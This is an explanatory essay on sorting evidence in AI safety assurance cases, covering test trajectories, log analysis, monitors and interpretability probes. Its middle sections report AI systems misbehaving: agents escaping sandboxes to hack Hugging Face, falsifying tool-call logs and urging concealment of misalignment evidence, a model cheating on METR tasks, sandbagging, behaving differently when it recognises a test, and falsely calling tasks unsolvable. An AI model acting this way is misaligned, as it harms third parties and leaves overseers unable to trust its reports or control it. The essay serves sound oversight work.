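# The kinds of evidence in an AI safety assurance case

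## What an assurance case is and how its evidence is sorted

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The practice comes from industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, which have to justify running a dangerous machine before it runs. Applying it to AI is much more recent. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, found few relevant publications from before 2020 and a sharp increase from 2024.

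The older practice does not fully suit AI systems. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, they can list its hazards in advance, and the same input gives the same output. Once they have verified the design, the case therefore stays largely settled until the design changes. A large language model is trained on a simple objective (predict the next token), and its developers find out afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour changes with the prompt, the tools attached to it and any further training. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not even know when the supplier has changed it. Lee and colleagues conclude that an AI case has to rest largely on how the system behaves when people test and monitor it, and that the evidence has to be renewed continually.

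### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes a fact, such as a test result, a log or a signed approval. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the fact, and it is the easiest of the three to leave unwritten.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit its code. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on the results. The agent may change files in one repository, run the tests and propose changes for a human to merge. It may not merge its own changes, read the live system's passwords or contact machines outside the company's network. The claim is that the agent will not act outside these permissions.

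Suppose the developer has run the agent on 2,000 test tasks and kept each trajectory, the full ordered record of prompts, reasoning text, tool calls, results and outputs. In some tasks, the testers left a password in a file that would have let the agent finish faster. No trajectory contains a forbidden action.

That is good evidence, but by itself it establishes only that no forbidden action turned up in 2,000 records. It supports the claim only if the recorder captured every action, the test tasks resemble the company's real work, the agent behaved as it would on an ordinary working day, and the company will run the same model and permission settings that were tested. A specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence is called a defeater, and the case must answer it. For example, an engineer might notice that the agent can start a background process that the recorder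 does not see. Another defeater, peculiar to AI, is evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently because of it.

The claim also has to be specific. "Will not act outside its permissions" could mean that the operating system denies the agent the password file, or that the agent can open the file but reliably declines to. Lee and colleagues call these control-based and intrinsic claims, and they count a refusal that comes from an outside filter as control-based, even if it looks like the model's own. The two kinds of claim need different evidence. An inspector can check file permissions in an afternoon, but a disposition to refuse can't be inspected that way, so the developer has to attack the model and see whether it opens the file.

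*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a useful way to write privacy claims, which also works for safety claims. Each claim has six elements: the asset to protect, the observer to protect it from, the channel through which that observer might learn about it, the disclosure that the parties allow, the guarantee, and the evidence. A claim that lacks any of these is hard to test and easy to overstate. Each claim also applies to a particular version of a workflow, never just to a named model. The coding agent's claim improves when written this way: "Version 3.2 of the agent, running under the permission file of 4 May, will make no tool call that the file forbids while it works on the billing repository." A test could show that this claim is false.

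### Defence, air traffic control and the first sortings

One of the standard definitions of a safety case comes from British defence procurement. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence released in January 2005, stopped mandating particular processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. Issue 4, the ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (June 2007), defines a safety case as an argument supported by evidence, which together must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" in showing that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

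The mandatory part of Issue 4 sets requirements for the evidence as a whole rather than listing types of evidence. The evidence must be compelling, and objective where possible. Its quantity and quality must match the potential risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. For an AI agent, the unfamiliarity alone makes this a demanding requirement. The evidence must also be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the argument, and the contractor must agree on the strategy for diversity with the official responsible for the system's safety.

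The clause on diversity gives the reason for sorting evidence but leaves the sorting to the contractor. If one team writes two test suites from the same list of concerns, the suites are two items of evidence, but they would probably miss the same problems. Judging diversity therefore requires some idea of which differences between items matter.

The same document requires most of the kinds of evidence that AI cases now use, although it scatters these requirements and has no heading for types of evidence. The contractor must show that the people and organisations whose tasks influence safety are competent. It must keep a log of hazards and control changes to the system. It must also record data from the system in use, check those data against the case, and investigate when they may refute it. The ministry may appoint an independent safety auditor. These are recognisably organisational, process,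 operational and institutional evidence. The guidance volume that now accompanies the standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), treats recording evidence as essential to safety management and has contractors keep it for audit.

Project teams that were given goals but no methods were unsure what would satisfy those goals. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose team had difficulty establishing the safety of the engine control and cockpit display software. Under their 2009 best-practice guide, the people who accept a safety argument check how the developer gathered the evidence and whether it is trustworthy, applicable and diverse enough. They also need proof that someone looked for counter-evidence. Any missing information that weakens confidence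 in a claim is an "assurance deficit", and a developer may leave one unresolved only if the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. This rule is sensible for a cockpit display but harder to apply to a coding agent, because nobody can say with much confidence how much closing a given gap would help.

The most useful distinction for AI comes from SW01, the software section of CAP 670, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety requirements for air traffic services. SW01 separates direct evidence, which concerns the system's behaviour, from backing evidence, which concerns whether the direct evidence should be trusted. The 2,000 trajectories are direct evidence. A check that the recorder caught every tool call is backing evidence, and so is a record that the tested model is the released one. Menon and colleagues have a similar requirement under another name: the developer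 must show that the software and its development process have the basic qualities needed to trust the evidence.

Direct evidence is closer than indirect evidence to the property that a case is about, but it isn't always stronger. *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a retrospective from the safety consultancy Adelard, lists the preferences in one revised standard: deterministic evidence over statistical, quantitative over qualitative, and direct over indirect. Adelard elsewhere describes compliance with quality-management standards and the skills of staff as having only an "indirect link" to the property. A quality-management certificate, for example, is only distantly related to what an agent does with a password. But a direct item without backing may be worth nothing. If nobody can tell which version of the agent produced the 2,000 clean trajectories, they may not be evidence about the version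 the case covers. How much weight each item deserves when several are combined is a separate problem with its own methods, and engineers still disagree about whether following a prescribed process is evidence of safety at all.

Researchers then tried to catalogue all the evidence that people submit. In *Classification, Structuring, and Assessment of Evidence For Safety*, Nair and de la Vara aimed to build a body of knowledge for safety professionals who handle large collections of evidence. Nair and others published a fuller review in 2014, with a taxonomy of evidence types for safety certification. Simula Research Laboratory (2012), where both men worked, published the extracted data as a technical report. Its branch for verification and validation results separates results from tools and results from manual work. Test results are further divided by objective, environment and target, with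 separate entries for stress, robustness, unit and system tests. Theorem proving, model checking, inspection and review also have entries.

A catalogue this detailed is useful for checking whether a submission is complete, but less useful for judging how diverse the evidence is. It lists unit tests and system tests separately, even though the same engineers could overlook the same problem in both.

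### Seven families from 112 studies

The most thorough sorting for AI is the one that Lee and colleagues made at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They searched four digital libraries, which returned 1,235 papers, and followed references outward from nine seed papers, which gave another 807. After filtering, a further round of reference-chasing and a quality check they had 112 studies, 35 of them preprints. From these they built taxonomies of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence falls into seven families:

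- **empirical**: tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and user studies;
- **comparative**: benchmarking against humans or older systems;
- **model-based**: risk estimates from probabilistic models and simulation;
- **expert-derived**: structured judgement, scenario exercises and forecasts;
- **formal verification**: proofs and static analysis;
- **operational and field data**: logs and drift reports, together with dashboards, audit trails and approval records;
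- **mechanistic**: analysis of the model's internals that explains why it behaves as it does.

Empirical evidence is the most common kind in the literature. By a count of the paper's table, about forty studies explicitly use it, while seventeen use operational data, eight use comparative evidence and six use mechanistic evidence.

They also report three recurring shortcomings. Many cases include a claim that a system is "no worse than" some baseline, but don't specify whether anybody assured the baseline or how many failures would be too many. Many include red-team results and audits without details of how independent, recent, reproducible or complete they are. At most 10% of the studies link their claims to operational monitoring and governance actions. Since seventeen studies, about 15% of the total, have operational data, some authors seem to put field data into a case without saying what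 reading of the data would overturn a claim. The defence ministry had required contractors to make roughly that connection between data and claims in 2007.

These findings come from papers, though, and a developer may monitor its systems closely without publishing anything about it. The 10% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of what the literature neglects but a poor guide to what companies do. The list dates from August 2025, so it omits later work. Some of the 112 papers do not concern AI and are included because they set out general principles of safety argument.

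### Seven classes for an AI case

The seven CSIRO families are based mostly on method. For an assurance case, it helps to sort evidence by how people produce it and how it tends to go wrong. This also gives seven classes, but they differ from the CSIRO families. The table lists one item of evidence from each class for the coding agent, with the nearest CSIRO family beside it.

| Class | An item from the coding agent's case | Nearest CSIRO family |
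|---|---|---|
| Direct technical | Trajectories from 2,000 test tasks, some with a password left within reach | Empirical; also mechanistic and formal verification |
| Process | A custody record of who held or could have changed the model, the permission file and the logs, and when | Operational and field data |
| Organisational | A roster naming an engineer with the authority to shut the agent off at any hour, and the timings from the last drill | None of its own |
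| Operational | The number of forbidden actions in the first 50,000 live tasks | Operational and field data |
| Expert | Security reviewers' written estimate of the chance that the agent gets round its permissions through a build script | Expert-derived |
| Comparative | How often human contractors with the same permissions overstepped them | Comparative |
| Institutional | A report from an outside assessor whom the developer cannot dismiss over a bad finding | None |

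Three of the CSIRO families (tests, proofs and studies of a model's internals) are grouped into one class here because they all examine the system itself, although the techniques are very different. Model-based risk analysis has no row because its results have the weaknesses of its inputs, which might be failure counts from live use or expert guesses.

The disagreement over governance records is more serious. Lee and colleagues group approval records and audit trails with field data, arguing that such records link operational data to oversight. But an approval record can mislead because a manager signed without reading, whereas a failure count can mislead because the monitor missed failures. Putting both in one category hides that a case may have plenty of one and none of the other. It also leaves no obvious place for an on-call engineer with authority to shut the system down.

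The CSIRO scheme has no family for institutions either. It includes regulators and accredited third parties, but as users of the finished case who validate it, store it in a registry and compare it with others. It treats conformity with standards as a type of argument. The scheme omits the idea that an outside body's powers and independence can themselves be evidence. A report from an assessor with full access to the logs is stronger evidence than the same report from one who saw only a slide deck. The selection of studies may explain part of the gap. It excluded general work on AI governance that had no link to safety cases, which would have removed much of the writing on auditors and regulators.

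These seven classes are a working division that no standard described above prescribes, and they overlap. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the same about their taxonomy, in which formal verification is its own family but also appears under mechanistic evidence. A single item can belong to two classes. The coding agent's log is technical evidence because it records what the agent did, and it is also process evidence because of its custody, meaning who could have edited it between the run and the review. A reviewer who accepts the content still has to ask about custody, because a log with a gap in it can look identical to a log of a quiet night. Kotevska and colleagues also point out that an audit log that proves compliance to a reviewer can leak information once somebody copies it into a general analytics system. If an agent has opened a password file, for example, its log may well contain the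 password.

### Four questions for every class

Overlap does little harm as long as a reviewer puts the same four questions to each item, whatever its label.

Evidence can be sorted by what it records. The trajectories record the agent's behaviour, the custody record covers files and people, and the assessor's report mostly covers other documents. The less directly an item records the agent's behaviour, the more argument it takes to connect the two.

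Evidence can be sorted by the claim it supports. The on-call roster supports the claim that somebody will stop the agent soon after it oversteps its permissions, but has no bearing on whether the agent will overstep them. Cases go wrong when evidence that somebody will stop the agent is mistakenly used to support the claim that it won't overstep. The contractors' record supports only a relative claim, that the agent is no worse than people were, and doesn't show whether people were good enough.

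Evidence can be sorted by who produces it. For the coding agent, the developer produces the test results, the custody record and quite possibly the failure count, and it picks the security reviewers. Nearly every item therefore depends on one party with an interest in the outcome. That doesn't make any of it false, but the assessor's report adds little if the assessor worked only from what the developer handed over.

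One of the four questions is how the evidence could look good while the system is unsafe. It resembles the search for counter-evidence that Menon and colleagues require, and each class of evidence has its own answers. The trajectories could be clean because the agent recognised the tests. The custody record could be flawless and describe a dangerous model that nobody tampered with. The drill could have gone well because everyone knew the date. The contractors could have overstepped constantly because their permissions were badly drawn up, which would make almost any agent look careful by comparison. The count of live failures could be zero because the monitor missed them. Suppose the monitor's recall, the share of real failures that it detects, is one in five. If the agent had taken three forbidden actions, and the monitor's chance of missing each was independent of the others, the monitor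 would have missed all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

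## Direct technical evidence from tests, logs and trajectories

Direct technical evidence comes from examining the system itself. For the coding agent, it is mainly the 2,000 test trajectories in which the agent took no forbidden action. The developer chose the tasks, tried to draw out the model's full ability, ran the tests and scored the results. The developer then has to read the trajectories and infer how the agent will behave outside the tests. The results can look normal even if there was an error at one of these steps.

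For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of public logs from agent tests and compared their findings with reports from evaluation bodies. They describe a chain of inferences from a score to a capability, and from the capability to useful and safe work in the real world. A pass rate can't show whether any of these inferences is sound. An agent that fixes a bug by working out the fault can get the same score as one that copies the repair from the project's version history.

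### From tasks to a score

The claim determines which tasks are worth running. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, separates maximal-capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations. Testers run a maximal-capability evaluation before the developer adds guardrails, and may use fine-tuning, elaborate prompts and extra tools to find the most the model can do. They run a safeguard evaluation with the guardrails on, mainly by varying the prompts.

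To claim in the assurance case that the coding agent couldn't get past its permissions even if it tried, the developer needs the first kind of test. Passing a safeguard evaluation supports only the weaker claim that the agent and its filters behaved under the prompts tested. Safeguard results also go out of date, so the Forum recommends repeating these evaluations after further training or the addition of a new tool.

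Drawing out a model's full ability is hard, and a poor result may reflect a flawed test. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and others in which supplying a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%. In one set of cyberattack tests, performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens the agent could use, so the token budget partly determined the score. Graders also commonly count a refusal as a failure, although a model that declines to write an exploit may be able to write one.

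A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one test, the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model contained a plan to answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would be penalised. When the test measures a dangerous capability, all these errors make the system look safer than it is.

During a run, the test environment can leak information to the agent. Agents have found the answers to security challenges in online blogs and have browsed to the benchmark's dataset. The environment can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only after the benchmark was in use.

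A person or, more often, a program then has to score the result. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems curated by human reviewers. A model writes a fix for each problem, and unit tests determine whether it passes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a 2026 audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they flagged. They found material faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected fixes that worked.

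Other tests covered more than the task description asked for. One task was based on a code change that fixed three separate faults in a mathematics library. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the fault described but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty problems are naturally overrepresented in such a group. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark, and this is a minimum because nobody audited the rest in the same way. The faults OpenAI describes made models look worse than they were, but other scoring faults make models look better. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which the maintainers of the software would have declined to merge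 about half of the passing SWE-bench solutions.

The problem persists in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, scoring rules alone changed a headline result by a factor of more than twenty when METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses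 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR's standard rule is to count such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no usable runs left. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

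Counting cheating as failure estimates how much work the model can do within the rules, which is what an employer would want to know. Counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model can do by any available means. The second estimate is more relevant to the coding agent's claim about permissions, because an agent that gets hold of a hidden answer is doing roughly what the claim rules out. But at 270 hours, that estimate is so far beyond the length of the tasks that it is worth very little. The list of cheating runs is more useful than any of the estimates, and METR could compile it only because it had the trajectories.

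METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but citing METR's evaluation in a safety case as an independent measurement of the model's capability would overstate the evidence, because the measurement had failed and OpenAI supplied part of the evidence used instead.

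### How to read a large set of logs

A log analysis can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate this on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following a policy document. The usual score is an estimate of the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If the agent attempted task *i* *n* times and succeeded *c* times, its score for that task is

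C(c, 5) / C(n, 5),

where C(c, 5) is the number of ways of choosing five attempts from *c*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. This is a severe measure of reliability: an agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts gets 126/252, or 0.5.

The researchers gave the logs, prompts and official answers to language models acting as judges, then checked every question by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

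The size of that rise should be interpreted carefully because the team began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks is bound to raise the average. The two averages imply that the models scored about 1.6% on the removed half. The correction is still justified if those tasks are faulty, so checking them by hand is especially important.

The team then looked at 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, a difference that a company choosing between them by score alone would have missed.

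Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK and US government institutes for AI testing and of METR, set out the current guidance as seven steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst decides what question the logs are to answer and collects the context, such as the model settings, the tools and the scoring rule.
2. **Prepare a database.** Incomplete runs and sensitive data come out, and the records get a common format.
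3. **Explore the logs.** People read a sample themselves, including passes, failures and suspiciously short successes, before they automate anything.
4. **Refine the question.** "Did the test work?" becomes a question about signals that somebody can detect, such as a refusal or a missing tool.
5. **Develop a scanner.** This is a program, often a language model with a written rubric, that looks for the signal in every log.
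6. **Validate the scanner.** Human labels on a varied sample show how often it is wrong.
7. **Use the results.** The analyst flags runs for action or carries out a proper statistical analysis.

Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking challenges. The team read a few transcripts and found that models were refusing key steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of these refusals, so the team wrote a scanner with four categories of refusal. When they checked its output against human labels, they found a type of refusal missing from the rubric, in which a model abandons the task and claims it is unsolvable.

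Validation is the step most likely to go wrong in a safety case, because the events of interest are rare. Suppose four of the coding agent's 2,000 trajectories contain a forbidden action. A scanner catches three of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 20. Its accuracy is 99%, lower than the 99.8% that a scanner would score by never flagging anything. More useful measures are its recall, the share of the forbidden actions it catches (3 in 4, or 75%), and its precision, the share of its flags that are right (3 in 23, or 13%).

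The poor precision is tolerable here. Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts looking for rare safety incidents to concentrate on avoiding misses, since a person can check the flagged cases by hand. The missed violation is a harder problem, because an engineer who read 200 of the 1,977 unflagged trajectories at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. Dubois and colleagues still recommend sampling the unflagged logs, and adding synthetic examples where real ones are scarce. They list the right size for a validation sample as an open question.

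Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections to log analysis. One is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find, which seems right given what GPT-5.6 Sol did to METR's suite. A more troublesome objection is that if language models read the logs, somebody has to check their work, which raises the same problem again. They reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible for a refusal or an improper refund, but the largest log investigation of 2026 suggests that it is less true for complicated behaviour.

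### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was responsible for most of this activity.

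OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days on site at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators worked from two sets of records. The first was a copy of an unsanctioned message board that the agents had set up on an internal service, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. It held about 1.2 million relevant entries, many of them file fragments, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning text. Most were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators matched messages to the agents that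 wrote and read them, so they could follow an idea from one agent to the next.

In this way the team found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. To test how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed the times and checked the method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

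The three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages. The humans then checked what they could.

For example, to study motive, the investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and had analysis agents label one or more reasons that appeared in each one's reasoning text. The analysis agents labeled 97 as seeking information about, or access to, the program that would score the test, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' trajectories, and 21 as trying to help other agents. When they had to pick one primary motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or trajectories for about 30%.

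METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is plausible because an estimated 30 to 40% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the instructions said that any other way would count as a failure. Many of the agents therefore looked for ways to deceive a scorer that they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts. But the investigators say that they lacked the time to inspect the classifications carefully and that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, so the ranking of motives is much less certain than the count of participants.

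The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls with a false recorded command or output. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. However, their scan missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board, and they could not rule out subtler falsification that left no trace. A trajectory is good evidence only if the agent could not alter it, so control over the logs matters as much as their content.

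The analysis agents also made errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR says it is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied in its analysis. Critics of log analysis had worried about this regress, but it is hard to see how anyone could have avoided it with so much to read.

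OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigation covered 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts date from the last week. The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigation's scope excluded several questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks a full inquiry into such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

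Those omissions are serious for a safety case. The records support firm statements about what the agents did that week and reasonable ones about why. They provide little evidence about what the next model will do, and none about whether OpenAI's repairs will work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident. That claim would be important in a safety case for the released product, but checking OpenAI's report was also outside METR's remit.

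Having logs did not prevent the attack either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

### When the model recognises the test

Even if the tasks, scores and logs are sound, the agent may not behave in ordinary use as it did in the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings in which people test a model. One reason is evaluation awareness, which is unusual because a more capable model is likely to be better at recognizing that it is being tested.

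Models' awareness that they are being evaluated can increase during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. They also found that this awareness affects behaviour, with models taking fewer covert actions when they recognised an evaluation than when they did not. In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not give a comparable rate.

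Suppose that the coding agent recognised the test in 412 of its 2,000 trajectories (20.6%). A reviewer who set those aside and relied on the other 1,588 would overestimate the strength of the evidence, for two reasons. First, an analyst can count only the awareness that appears in the record, and the agent may have recognised other tests without writing anything about them. Second, the recognised tests are unlikely to be a random sample. A password left within easy reach is the sort of detail that makes a task look staged, so the excluded trajectories may be mostly the ones that mattered to the claim.

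Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were being scored, and much of what they did came from mistaken ideas about the scorer. They might never do some of it in ordinary work, where there is no benchmark to beat. Test behaviour can be better or worse than real behaviour, so a developer can't assume that real behaviour will be worse by some safe margin.

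Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by using real repositories and removing telltale names from file paths. They can also compare how often a model mentions tests during evaluations and during real use, which Dubois and colleagues suggest as a baseline in their guide. If the rates are equal, the mentions are poor evidence that the model can tell the two apart. The guide also includes a sample scanner that records whether a model seems to suspect it is being tested, which details made it suspicious, and whether the suspicion appears only in its reasoning. But the guide lists the best way to detect evaluation awareness as an open question.

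Specialists disagree about how bad the situation already is. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Mallen told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to serve any long-term goal. Both could be right, since Mallen's claim is about current models, but the evidence for it comes from the kind of evaluation that Selsam expects to stop working.

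### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of this evidence comes from reasoning text, which a model writes before it acts or answers. This text is especially useful because it can reveal an intention before any action does. It can also show that a model considered cheating and decided against it, which a final answer can't reveal. In the Hugging Face transcripts, one agent wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Tool calls alone would not have shown whether the agents understood that they were out of bounds.

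Those agents put a lot of effort into disguising their actions but little into disguising their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning text. If developers penalise a model for writing bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. A safety case should therefore include a statement that nobody trained the model against its reasoning text, because this supports every conclusion a monitor draws from that text.

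A model's written reasoning is better evidence of a violation than of its absence. If a coding agent writes that it will open a password file it isn't allowed to open, and then opens it, a reviewer has strong evidence that it knowingly broke the rule. If the agent writes nothing suspicious, the reviewer learns less, because the model might have decided without putting the decision into words, or the words might not reflect what determined the action. Investigators at OpenAI also found that reasoning snippets often made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

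This evidence can lose value from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is less monitorable, meaning that its reasoning text is a poorer guide to its behaviour. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor will work as well on a new model as it did on an older one. This matters more because OpenAI plans to increase oversight through chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of this text, as part of its response to the Hugging Face incident.

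In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models show far fewer of these tendencies, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included an attempt by one instance to get another to conceal evidence of misalignment.

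If both open misbehaviour and its absence were grounds for concern, no observation could reassure anybody. Developers can avoid this problem by separately measuring how well their monitors detect misbehaviour. If a developer plants known violations in the logs and its monitor finds nearly all of them, a later fall in detected misbehaviour is more likely to be genuine. METR says that a traditional test before release can't settle the matter, because an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

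### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by examining the numbers inside a model while it runs. Few of the studies Lee and colleagues collected use such evidence, so there is little experience with it in safety cases.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector *h*. A probe calculates a score,

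s = w · h + b,

with weights *w* and an offset *b* that researchers fit to examples of, say, honest and deceptive answers. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses caused false alarms. Their probe then caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

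The researchers still judged that this was not a robust defence. If one in every hundred of 50,000 live tasks raised a false alarm, people would have to investigate 500 tasks. The high detection rate also applies to kinds of deception the researchers had examples of, and a new model may deceive in other ways.

Internal evidence can be particularly helpful for studying evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 report on the model's testing, Anthropic described finding internal patterns associated with recognising a test and suppressing them while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour increased in some of the tests. A developer can learn from such an experiment that some good results depended on the model recognising the test, which would be hard to learn from its answers alone. But suppressing an internal pattern may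 also disturb other things, so the altered model only approximates the model in ordinary use.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included analysis of the model's internals and searches of its training data. The fourth team had access to neither the internals nor the training data. This result is encouraging, but because the successful teams had the training data, it is hard to say how much the analysis of internals contributed. The teams were also looking for an objective that the researchers had planted. If a team finds nothing in an ordinary model, it can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the team missed it.

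For the coding agent, a probe could serve as a second detector alongside the log scanner, and it might well make different mistakes. To find out, the developer would have to run both on the same trajectories, including some with planted violations, and count the violations that both detectors missed. An outside assessor would need access to the model's internals to repeat the test, and a company that rents its model from a supplier often lacks that access itself.

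## Process evidence from custody, review and sign-off records

Process evidence is the record of what people did to a system and to the evidence about it: who changed the model, who ran the tests and with what settings, who has held the logs since, and who approved the result. A reviewer can learn little from it about how the agent behaves. But the coding agent's 2,000 clean trajectories are useful evidence only if they came from the version the company will run and nobody altered them afterwards, and the reviewer needs records to establish both.

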